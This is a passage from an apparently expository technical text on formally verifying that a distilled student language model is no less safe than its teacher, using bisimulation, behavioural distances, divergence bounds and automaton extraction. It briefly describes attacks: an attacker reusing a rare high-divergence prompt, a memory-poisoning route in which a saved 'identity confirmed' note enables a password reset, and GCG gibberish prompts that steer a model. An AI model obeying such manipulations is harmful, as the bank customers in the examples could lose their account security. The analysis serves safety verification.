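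For the two-turn student, the bound is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The student's probability of harm is therefore at most 0.036 + 0.0975, or about 0.13. The true probability is 0.028, so the guarantee is correct but loose.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a two-sided version. If two states are ε-bisimilar, meaning that a symmetric ε-simulation relates them, the probabilities of any set of k-step transcripts differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The largest such difference between two distributions is their total variation distance. No tighter general bound exists, because some processes reach this one exactly. In Bian and Abate's example, an event never occurs in one process but occurs with probability ε at every step in the other.

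| Mismatch per step | 100 steps | 2,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.634 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0.865 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

If each step is one token, 2,000 steps make up a single long reply, and even a mismatch of 0.0001 per token allows a total difference of about 0.18 over that reply. Bian and Abate interpret this total as how well an observer can tell the two models apart. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which model produces a transcript, and an observer sees only that transcript. The best possible observer guesses the model correctly with probability ½ + ½ × 0.18, or 0.59.

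### Conversations without a fixed length

The bound approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, so it is useless for a conversation with no length limit. A better proof would not fix this. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three states that are all ε-bisimilar to one another, for any positive ε, but eventually reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1.

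They also describe a bound, due to Haesaert and co-authors, that does hold for runs of unlimited length. It requires a separate label for states from which the goal can't be reached. The two probabilities of ever reaching the goal then differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the process reaches the goal or a labelled state. Suppose the mismatch ε is 0.001 per reply, and a conversation takes eight replies on average to reach harm or a point where harm is no longer possible. The probabilities of harm then differ by at most 0.008, even if a few conversations run to hundreds of replies. Most language models give every token some positive probability, so in practice harm stops being possible only when the conversation ends, and the expected number of steps is roughly the average length of a conversation.

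### Definitions that look alike

A developer who reads that a student is "approximately bisimilar with precision 0.01" needs to know which definition is meant. Spork and colleagues compare eight definitions. One popular definition compares only closed sets, meaning sets that contain every partner of each of their members. It can accept two processes with opposite behaviour, even though it seems a natural extension of exact bisimulation.

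Bian and Abate show how a definition that checks only closed sets can accept a student that behaves differently from its teacher. Their example has 101 states whose probability of leaking a password at the next step rises from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01, and the relation pairs each state with its neighbours. Any closed set that contains one of these states must contain all 101, so the definition checks only the probability of entering the group as a whole. Suppose the teacher moves to the state that never leaks and the student to the state that always does. Both enter the group with probability 1, so the definition accepts the pair with a tolerance of 0.01, although the student leaks within two steps and the teacher doesn't. The condition that compares μ(E) with ν(R(E)) rejects the pair because it applies to every set E.

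That condition isn't transitive, and it shouldn't be, because a long row of small differences could then connect opposites again. Tolerances add up instead, so if a student is within 0.001 of its teacher and a quantised copy of the student is within 0.002 of the student, the copy is within 0.003 of the teacher. Some of the other definitions require an equivalence relation so that an engineer can merge related states. Spork and colleagues prove that several of these definitions are NP-complete to decide, including one under which two processes match if small changes to the probabilities would make them exactly bisimilar.

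### Behavioural distances

Desharnais and colleagues summarise the difference between two processes in one number. They replace true-or-false formulas with formulas that take a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the formula holds. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value that any formula gives them, and it is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

Franck van Breugel and James Worrell found an equivalent definition that uses couplings. States with different labels have distance 1. The distance between any other two states is the expected distance between their next states, under the coupling that minimizes it. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* that this distance is the lowest achievable probability that the two models' labels ever differ when the models run side by side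 and the coupling can be chosen at every step.

If a student is at distance 0.05 from its teacher, its probability of ever leaking a password is within 0.05 of the teacher's, and the same holds for every other property that the logic can express. A developer who can accept an error of 0.1 could compute these probabilities for only one of the models. This distance accounts for errors that accumulate over steps, whereas a tolerance ε doesn't. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* defines distance as the smallest tolerance at which two models match. Two models with a mismatch of 0.0001 at each of 2,000 steps are 0.0001 apart by that definition, but they may be 0.18 apart by the distance used here.

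Distances can also be used for systems with several parts. Desharnais and colleagues prove that the distance between two combined systems is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts. If a planning student is 0.01 from its teacher and a checking student is 0.02 from its own, the two students together are at most 0.03 from the two teachers together. The result covers processes in which the environment chooses the actions and everything else is chance.

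### Discounting later steps

Many versions of the distance include a discount factor c between 0 and 1, which shrinks differences more the later they appear. Desharnais and colleagues compare a process that takes a particular step with probability p and another that takes it with probability q. The distance between the two processes is c·|p − q|. If both first take an extra step with probability 1, the distance falls to c²·|p − q|, even though p and q are unchanged.

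Discounting makes late failures look small, which is a serious distortion for safety. Let the discount factor c be 0.9, and suppose the student behaves exactly like the teacher for 49 replies and then always leaks a password, which the teacher never does. The discounted distance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. To get a guarantee about the first n steps, we divide the distance by cⁿ. For n = 50 this gives a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. A discounted distance is informative if conversations are short or if early behaviour matters more.

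Discounting became common partly because it makes the distance easier to compute. In *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems*, van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell (2008) explain that formulas looking more than n steps ahead can add at most cⁿ to the distance, where c is the discount factor. An algorithm can therefore ignore these formulas once n is large enough for the accuracy it needs. Without a discount, late differences count in full and can't be ignored in this way. The three researchers handled this case with Alfred Tarski's general procedure for deciding statements about real numbers, which is slow.

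According to *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* (2017), Chen, van Breugel and Worrell showed in 2012 that linear programming can compute the distance for Markov chains faster, in polynomial time. The problem is harder for probabilistic automata, which have open choices. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (2019) reports that the first procedure for approximating the undiscounted distance took doubly exponential time and that later work brought the problem into PSPACE, while the discounted distance takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest tolerance ε is also feasible, though Bian and Abate cite a running time of order n⁷ for n states. All these methods need a list of the states.

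The behavioural distance is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two models' transcripts, and a computer can find it in practice. A developer might prefer to compute the total variation distance itself, since an observer sees only transcripts, but for transcripts of unlimited length, even deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

### When a tiny change moves the distance from 0 to 1

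Without a discount, a small change in probabilities can cause a large change in distance. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* compares two coins tossed forever. If both are fair, their distance is 0. If one lands on tails with probability 0.5 + ε, the distance is 1 for any positive ε, because the surplus of tails over heads grows without limit for the biased coin but keeps returning to zero for the fair one. Similarly, an assistant that forever chose between two harmless greetings with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 would be at the maximum distance from one that chose evenly.

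A pair of states keeps a small distance under small changes in the probabilities if it is *robustly bisimilar*, which means that some coupling brings both processes into the same state with probability 1. After that, the coupled processes stay in the same state as each other. Fatmi and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for bisimilar states, this condition is also necessary. They then extended the analysis to states that already differ. In one of their examples, two pairs of states each have a distance of 0.05, but a slight change in one probability leaves the first distance close to 0.05 and raises the second to 1. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

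The 2025 paper compared ordinary bisimulation with robust bisimilarity on standard benchmark models, including one of an anonymity protocol with 111,294 states. Ordinary bisimulation merges these into 81 states in about a fifth of a second, while robust bisimilarity leaves 38,770 and takes 49 minutes. So about a third of the states that ordinary bisimulation removes can be merged only if the probabilities are exactly right.

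A student and a teacher are separate processes, so the only state they can share is a final one, such as "conversation over". If every conversation is certain to end, both models reach that state and small errors have small effects. A cap on the number of messages is enough to ensure that every conversation ends.

### What a distillation loss guarantees

Developers don't normally measure any of these distances, but they do measure the distillation loss. It includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q) from the opening section, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. To turn a loss per token into a statement about whole texts, write P and Q for the two models' probabilities of a text x₁…xₙ. Each is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

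log(P(x)/Q(x)) = Σ log(p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)).

The divergence D(P‖Q) between the teacher's distribution over whole texts, P, and the student's, Q, is the sum of the expected per-token divergences on texts sampled from the teacher. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

Two standard inequalities convert a divergence D, measured in nats, into an upper bound on total variation distance, which can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality gives √(D/2). For 5 nats this is 1.58, so the bound rules nothing out. At 0.01 nats per token, the same is true for any text longer than 200 tokens. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives √(1 − e⁻ᴰ), which never exceeds 1, but for 5 nats it is still 0.997. Guaranteeing a total variation distance of at most 0.01 through Pinsker's inequality would require a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats for the whole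 text, or 0.0000004 nats per token for a 500-token text.

A divergence of 5 nats doesn't show whether a student is safe. The two models might differ only in punctuation and phrasing. But the student could also begin a harmful text with probability 0.993, using a first token that the teacher never uses, and otherwise copy the teacher exactly. Its divergence would then be −ln(1 − 0.993), or about 5 nats, all from the first token. Later tokens in the teacher's texts would add nothing, so the average over 500 tokens would be about 0.01 nats per token.

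### Whose texts the average is taken over

This student's loss stays small because D(P‖Q) is an average over the teacher's texts, which leaves out how the student continues a text that the teacher never starts. A student that departs with probability 0.01 has the same loss, about 0.01 nats, whether it then tells a joke or deletes a customer's account. If the training texts come from a dataset instead of the teacher, the average is over the contexts in that dataset, and the sum is no longer the divergence between the two models' texts.

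The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), averages log(Q/P) over texts that the student writes. It therefore covers the contexts that the student reaches, and it is infinite if the student can write something that the teacher never would. It is the better measure for a one-way safety claim, but it barely increases when the student drops a warning that the teacher gives.

Either version is also an average over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a divergence of 50 nats and the rest agree perfectly, the average is 0.005 nats. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time. Estimating the average from a sample of prompts also introduces sampling error.

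### Rare harm needs a bound on ratios

Suppose one in a million of the teacher's texts is harmful. If the total variation distance between teacher and student is 0.01, the student's probability of producing a harmful text could be as high as 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. At a million texts a day, the expected number of harmful texts could rise from one to about 10,000. An additive error bound is useful only if it is small compared with the probability of the harm the developer wants to exclude, so very rare harms require an extremely close match.

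The alternative is to limit the ratio of the student's probabilities to the teacher's. Suppose that in every context, the student's probability q for each token is at most eᶜ times the teacher's probability p, so that log(q/p) ≤ c. Multiplying over n tokens gives Q(x) ≤ eᶜⁿ·P(x) for every text x of that length. Summing over all harmful texts shows that the student's probability of harm is at most eᶜⁿ times the teacher's. If c is 0.01 and the text has 500 tokens, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, so if the teacher's probability of harm is one in a million, the student's is at most about one in 6,700. Under the same assumption, the tightest bound the additive method can give on the total difference is 0.993.

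The next table shows the most harm each kind of bound allows when the teacher does harm in one text in a million. Each bound applies to the whole text.

| Quantity with a known bound | Bound of 0.01 | Bound of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1 in 100 | not applicable |
| D(P‖Q), average over the teacher's texts | 1 in 100 | 99.3% |
| D(Q‖P), average over the student's texts | 1 in 640 | 41% |
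| log(Q/P), maximum over all texts | 1.01 in a million | 148 in a million |

The last two rows are based on the same log-ratio. The reverse divergence is its average over the student's texts, and the last row uses its maximum. The average can be low even when a few texts have a very high ratio, and these may include the harmful texts.

The maximum is much harder to establish because it has to hold in every context, including untested ones. One way is to prove a limit on how much the two models' logits differ, where logits are the raw scores that a network converts into token probabilities. If no logit differs by more than δ, no log-probability differs by more than 2δ at a temperature of 1, so c can be set to 2δ. The limit would have to be tight, because keeping the student from doing more than twice the teacher's harm over 2,000 tokens requires a c of at most 0.00035, which means the logits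 must agree to within about 0.00017.

Limiting the log-ratio on every token also rejects students for harmless differences. If the teacher uses a common word with probability 0.5 and the student with probability 0.6, the log-ratio is already 0.18. Harm-ordered simulation can relax this limit by requiring μ(E) ≤ eᶜ·ν(R(E)) for every set E, which amounts to widening the teacher's pipes in the flow network by a factor of eᶜ. The proof about harm still holds with an extra factor of eᶜ at each step, and the student is still allowed to refuse more often than the teacher.

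The factor can also vary from state to state. In the two-turn example, the start states match with a factor of 1 and the partial-help states with a factor of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The student's total probability of harm is therefore at most 1.5 × 0.036 = 0.054, compared with a bound of about 0.13 under the additive tolerance. If the teacher never does harm, the bound is zero however large the factor is, so the student never does harm either.

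## Where do learned models break the finite-state assumption?

Every check so far, exact or approximate, needs a finite list of states for each model. In principle, a language model has one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the text the model can currently read. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the context window (the longest text the model can read at once) holds K of them, there are T + T² + … + Tᴷ possible states. At each step the model adds a token, and once the window is full it drops the oldest one, which makes the process a finite Markov chain.

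They built the whole chain for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. After training a small network on a sequence of 40 binary digits, they gave it every possible context and recorded its probabilities in a 14 × 14 table. The algorithms described earlier could compare two models this small almost instantly.

Until the context window is full, the text only grows, so the process cannot return to an earlier state. A conversation that ends by then has no loops, so the original theorems about finite processes cover it. If the software continues by dropping old tokens, states can recur, and the later theorems for processes with loops apply. Dropping tokens also merges conversations that differ only in the dropped part into the same state. A student with a shorter window than its teacher merges more conversations, so it might lose an opening instruction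 to check every customer's identity while that instruction is still in the teacher's window.

### Counting the states

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024, giving it about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states. Comparing two models of this size with the faster simulation algorithm would take around 10¹⁴⁴⁵² steps. For its successor, GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transition probabilities at about 10⁹⁶³², compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training data. Even if conversations are limited to 20 tokens, about one sentence, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

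The theorems therefore hold and the algorithm would eventually finish, but no computer could store the list of states. Such a check is feasible only if many contexts can share a state.

### When two contexts can share a state

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) defines two contexts u and u′ as equivalent if, for every continuation w, the model has the same next-token distribution after uw as after u′w. This relation is a congruence: adding the same token to two equivalent contexts produces two equivalent contexts. Each equivalence class can therefore serve as a single state, and a language model is finite-state in this sense if it has finitely many classes.

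Carrasco and colleagues describe a model that can only write the letter *a* or stop. It usually continues with probability 0.6, but after certain numbers of letters the probability is 0.4. If the gaps between those numbers keep growing, the model has only two next-token distributions but infinitely many classes, because predicting all its later changes requires knowing exactly how many letters it has written.

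*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, which counts a language model as finite-state if some weighted finite automaton, possibly one that makes hidden choices, gives every text the same probability as the model does. Suppose a model picks one of two coins without revealing which, then reports tosses of that coin until it stops at random. The coins land on heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Two hidden states describe the tossing completely, but the probability that the next toss is heads, given the tosses so far, depends on the surplus of heads over tails, which can take infinitely many values. The model is therefore finite-state by the wider definition but has infinitely many classes by the stricter one. Deng and colleagues' simulation suits the wider definition because it can pair a state with a distribution over hidden states.

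### Why trained models offer few exact merges

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, compute the next token from an internal state at the last position of the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never lead to the same last-position state. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values that a random draw hits with probability 0. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one network that gives the two prompts different states. They then show that the states remain different after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

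*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from internal states to next-token distributions. Under the theorem's assumptions, no two contexts that fit in the window are equivalent, so the congruence does not reduce the number of states.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model they tried. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. Quantising three models to 4 or 8 bits increased the smallest distance between prompts.

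The theorem treats parameters as real numbers, whereas computers round them. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the last-position state consists of 768 numbers. If each number has 16 bits, there are at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹. This is far fewer than the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts, so some prompts must collide, meaning they share the same state. A random search would practically never find two such prompts. A collision also wouldn't be enough to merge them, because a transformer uses stored values from all the earlier positions when it computes later tokens.

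A developer can look for coarser merges instead. Carrasco and colleagues list several, such as treating two distributions as equal if they have the same most likely tokens, or if each token's probability falls in the same interval. With ten equal intervals, only tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 can affect whether two distributions count as equal, and each distribution has at most ten of those. This hides differences that matter for safety, because it treats a harmful token with probability 0.02 like one with probability 0.00001. The intervals would have to be much finer near zero, at least for harmful replies.

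Allowing a tolerance can make a model much smaller. A model that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.1 of the *a*-writing model after every text, but it needs only one class, while the *a*-writing model needs infinitely many. However, as the previous section explained, closeness is not transitive, so a tolerance doesn't determine which contexts to group together.

### Which part of the method fails?

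Some other features of real systems invalidate part of the theory, some leave no algorithm that always gives an answer, and some only increase the time and memory the check takes.

| Feature | What fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states made of real numbers | the algorithm and part of the theory; on real hardware, only the budget | fixed precision, or theory for continuous states |
| Positive probability for every token | "never" properties, and bounds for endless conversations | a length limit, or truncated sampling |
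| Probabilities that the network computes on demand | the budget | coarser states |
| Unlimited files or memory | the algorithm and part of the theory | a limit on the number of steps |
| Sampling settings and rounding | exact matching | open choices, or a tolerance |
| Training after the check | nothing, but the result describes the old model | a new check |

### Hidden states made of real numbers

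A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that if the list has D numbers of k bits each, the network is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. For 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, that is about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ states, close to the number of contexts in GPT-2. A recurrent network on real hardware is therefore finite, but it again has too many states to check with the available compute.

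With unlimited precision, a single number can store a text of any length. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) describes how Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this in the 1990s. Siegelmann and Sontag's network encodes a string of bits as a fraction in base 4 and uses it as a stack, adding and removing bits. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network will ever reach a harmful state.

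The most useful guarantee, that the student does no more harm than its teacher, still holds with infinitely many states, because the earlier proof doesn't depend on how many there are. However, we lose the algorithm that finds the relation, some of the results for failure simulation, and the guarantee that a relation exists whenever every test favours the student.

If a text model's hidden state depends only on the text so far, the model can reach only countably many states, because there are only countably many finite texts. Analysing it therefore doesn't require the theory of continuous state spaces, which replaces sums over states with integrals. That theory becomes necessary when the inputs are continuous, as with a robot's sensor readings.

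### When "never" becomes "rarely"

The softmax function converts a language model's logits z into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability in every context, and so does every text. The teacher therefore cannot strictly satisfy "the assistant never leaks a password", and a student cannot inherit that guarantee from it. Bounds such as "the assistant leaks a password in at most one conversation in a million" still make sense, and the theorems still apply to them.

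Conversations that never end are more of a problem. Zekri and colleagues show that a chain with a sliding window eventually enters a single group of states that contains every full window. Every text that fits in the window, including harmful text, therefore appears eventually with probability 1. The teacher and the student are then both certain to do harm at some point, so the student's probability of ever doing harm is trivially no higher than the teacher's.

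Something that happens "sooner or later" may take longer than the age of the universe. Even the 14-state toy model took about 30 steps to settle into its long-run behaviour at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. Comparing models over conversations of limited length is therefore more informative than comparing them over unlimited time.

Truncated sampling is another repair. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most likely tokens and sets the probability of the rest to zero, so it can again be true that a model never produces a given token. But the student may keep a token that the teacher drops. The ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is then infinite, and the ratio bounds from the previous section no longer apply to that token. Without truncation the ratio is always finite, though it may be very large.

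### What networks can represent as texts grow longer

The simulation algorithm takes a list of transition probabilities as input, but a network computes them on demand from far fewer parameters than the list has entries. To find out how much a small network can describe, researchers study which *languages*, or sets of texts, a network can recognise, meaning that it accepts every text in the set and no others. They usually allow texts of any length.

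Recurrent networks with fixed precision can recognise every language that a finite automaton can. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that fixed-precision transformers recognise only some of these languages, and that the set depends on the details of the model. In their simplified transformer, each position reads only from the other position with the highest score. This transformer cannot determine whether a text has an even number of tokens, so a student of this type could not exactly match a recurrent teacher that does so for messages of any length.

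Other assumptions about rounding let transformers recognise languages that finite automata cannot. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that, with slightly looser rounding, fixed-precision transformers recognise exactly the languages of a logic that can count. This logic can state, for instance, that one symbol has occurred more often than another, which no finite automaton can track in texts of unlimited length. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a two-layer transformer that recognises well-formed strings of brackets, which is also beyond finite automata. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes models by whether the number of bits stays fixed, grows with the length of the text, or has no limit. With fixed precision and a fixed window, all of these models are finite.

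Precision also affects what a quantised student can do. According to *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026), a one-layer transformer of a certain form can test whether two 13-bit inputs are equal with 8 bits of precision, but no transformer of that form can do so with 6. A large network has other ways to test equality, but the result shows that removing two bits can eliminate a function altogether rather than just add a little noise.

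### How hard it is to compare a network with an automaton

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that their transformers can be doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent automaton. One of their example transformers accepts only texts that contain the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter. To check the order, it only has to compare each number with the one before. Adding a bit to each number makes the transformer slightly larger but doubles how many numbers the text must contain. In a more elaborate version, the shortest accepted text is doubly exponentially long.

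As a result, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. In the worst case, an algorithm for an EXPSPACE-complete problem needs exponential memory and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time. The first problem matters for safety if "accepts" means "does something harmful".

Texts that long would never fit in a real context window. With a length limit, the problem is in NP, because anyone can confirm a proposed harmful text by running the network on it. A certificate has to confirm that no harmful text exists, which is the difficult part.

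Marzouk and de la Higuera first show that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model with unlimited precision is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. Their automaton has one state, from which it writes the letter *a* or stops, each with probability ½. The network does the same while simulating a computer program in its hidden state, but it changes its probabilities if the program halts. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs for ever, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

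The comparison is also provably EXP-hard when it covers only texts up to a given length. In the proof, the length limit is written in binary, so time that is exponential in the number of digits may be only polynomial in the limit itself.

Their third result is more relevant to real networks. It is NP-hard to decide whether there is a text, up to a certain length, to which the two models give probabilities that differ by more than a threshold. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, and each text represents one way of making the variables true or false. The automaton picks a hidden clause at random and is more likely to stop at the end of the text if the text satisfies that clause, so texts that satisfy more clauses have higher probabilities. The network gives all texts of the same length the same probability, regardless of the formula. Finding the largest difference therefore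 requires finding the text that satisfies the most clauses, which is a well-known hard problem.

In this proof the network has only two hidden units and needs only two bits per number, so the difficulty comes from the automaton's hidden choice. Restricting the network further would not remove the difficulty, but using an automaton without hidden choices might. Similarly, for ordinary automata, which have no probabilities, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that checking equivalence takes polynomial time if they are deterministic and is PSPACE-complete otherwise.

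These are worst-case results, and a particular student and teacher might be easier to compare, but there is little experience with such comparisons. The 2026 lecture notes mention only a few works on verifying transformers, all about robustness to input changes.

### Tools, files and memory

If an agent can save notes and read them later, its state includes those notes as well as the text in its context window. One gigabyte of storage has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. This is still finite, so the finite-state assumption holds, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation the check needs.

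If an agent's storage can grow without limit, the model can use it as the tape of a Turing machine, and whether the agent ever does harm becomes undecidable in general. Such results depend heavily on their idealised assumptions. For example, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves limits on what infinite-precision transformers can compute, but points out that they don't carry over to finite-precision transformers or to agents built on them.

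A limit on the number of steps makes the process finite again, as long as each tool can return only finitely many different results. The developer can treat whatever a tool returns as an open choice, like a customer's message, and compare only the two models, without modelling the tools in detail. Because parallel composition preserves simulation, the result still holds when both models are connected to the same tool.

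Memory that lasts between conversations is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank's assistant can save the note "identity confirmed". An attacker might persuade the student to save it in one conversation and ask for a password reset in the next. A check that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss this attack. The check has to cover both conversations together or every possible state of the memory at the start of a conversation.

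### Settings, rounding and later training

A description of the teacher can leave sampling settings such as temperature open, as in the earlier example. Temperature is continuous, so a teacher that may use any value has infinitely many distributions in each state, but the theorems for processes with loops require finitely many. Restricting the temperature to two decimal places between 0 and 2 leaves 201 settings.

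The same model at the same setting can also give slightly different probabilities in different runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling at once. Bergsträßer and colleagues warn that their fixed-precision results assume a fixed order of evaluation.

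A small tolerance usually covers these differences, but it fails at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the choice, so a token's probability jumps from 0 to 1. The description would have to allow either token.

Training the student further after the check creates a different process. The old certificate is still correct for the earlier version, but it doesn't cover the one now in use. If someone can bound the difference between the two versions, they can add that bound to the existing tolerance. Otherwise they need to check the new version.

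Some updates are designed to preserve old behaviour. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add words to a model by training only the parameters that represent the new tokens. In their theory, transitions between the old tokens stay the same, so a certificate would still cover conversations without new words. But the theory assumes that the model never writes a new token unprompted, which their experiments don't enforce. If a system keeps learning while in use, its parameters become part of the state.

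### Are there few enough meaningful contexts to list?

Most of GPT-2's 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible contexts are gibberish. Pethkar and colleagues argue that the number of examples a model needs to learn a new token depends on the effective branching of natural language, roughly the number of tokens that can sensibly come next, rather than on the exponentially growing number of possible token sequences. They assume that each token's probability is either zero or at least some constant c, so at most 1/c tokens can follow any context. They note that top-k sampling and similar methods have this effect in practice.

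If the same reasoning applied to verification, a developer could list the meaningful contexts and ignore the rest. The table gives the number of meaningful contexts for several assumed branching factors.

| Tokens that can come next | Texts of 20 tokens | Texts of 100 tokens | Texts of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 (all of them) | 10⁹⁴ | 10⁴⁷⁰ | 10⁴⁸¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰²⁴ |
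| 2 | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1.1 on average | 7 | 14,000 | 10⁴² |

The reduction is huge, but the totals are still far too large except for short texts with very little choice. Contexts with similar meanings would still have to share states, which is rarely possible exactly in trained models.

A model can learn a word well without seeing its rare uses, but verifying a safety claim means covering rare contexts too. Pethkar and colleagues' main results also assume that the next token depends only on the current one. They acknowledge that a real model's prediction depends on the whole context window, and they extend the theory to longer contexts by treating sequences of tokens as units.

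There is direct evidence that gibberish can steer a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes searches for a prompt that would make a model reproduce a given dataset. The original prompts had an average negative log-probability of 2.8 per token, which corresponds to a choice among about 16 equally likely tokens. Prompts found by GCG, a gradient-based search, averaged 11.7, or about 120,000 equally likely tokens, so they were about as predictable to the model as random tokens. Yet the GCG prompts reduced the model's average loss on the data from 0.523 with no prompt to 0.470. The original prompts reduced it to 0.410.

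Truncated sampling can limit the branching of a model's replies, but it doesn't limit what customers type. A developer could do that by replacing free text with a menu. If customers choose from ten options and the assistant chooses from three fixed replies, six exchanges allow 30⁶ (729 million) possible conversations, few enough for a computer to list.

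## Can a finite model be extracted from a learned one and checked instead?

A developer who can't list all of a network's contexts can try to build a much smaller finite model that makes nearly the same predictions, and run the simulation check on that instead. Early methods extracted automata that only accept or reject a text. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extracted automata with probabilities from recurrent networks, and later researchers applied similar methods to GPT-2. The finite model is easy to check, but the result carries over to the network only if somebody has proved a link between the two, and extraction normally doesn't include that proof.

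### How extraction works

The 2019 method adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton by asking questions about it. It needs only the network's next-token probabilities, not its weights. The result is a *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton*, in which every state has one next-token distribution and every token leads to exactly one next state. The method has four steps:

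1. Fill in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a text (a prefix) and each column for a possible continuation. The entry is the probability of the continuation's last token, given everything before it. At first the only row is the empty text, and the columns are the single tokens.
2. Extend the table. The algorithm adds each possible token to each prefix. If the result resembles no existing row, it becomes a new row. If two rows look alike but differ once the same token follows both, the algorithm adds a column that separates them.
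3. Group similar rows. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.
4. Search for a counterexample, which is a text after which the automaton and the network disagree by more than a set tolerance. If the search finds one, add all its prefixes as rows and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the bank's assistant gives the same greeting whether or not the customer has entered a security code. When the customer then asks for a password reset, the assistant resets the password if the code was entered and asks for identification otherwise. Step 2 can detect this difference and give the prefixes with and without the code separate states.

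The table contains conditional probabilities because every long text is very improbable as a whole. If the algorithm compared the probabilities of whole texts, nearly all long texts would look the same.

### Which prefixes share a state?

Trained networks rarely allow exact merges, so Weiss and colleagues treat two rows as alike if no entry differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. A tolerance can allow more than one grouping. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with a tolerance of 0.15 and three states that continue the text with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The middle state can join either neighbour but not both, and the resulting automaton has two or three states depending on the choice.

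Their own algorithm avoids the ambiguity by using the equal probability intervals from the previous section, which allow only one grouping. They prove that if the number of groups is finite, the algorithm stops and returns the smallest automaton that agrees with the network at this level of precision. But the proof requires step 4 to find a counterexample whenever one exists, which no practical search can guarantee for a large network.

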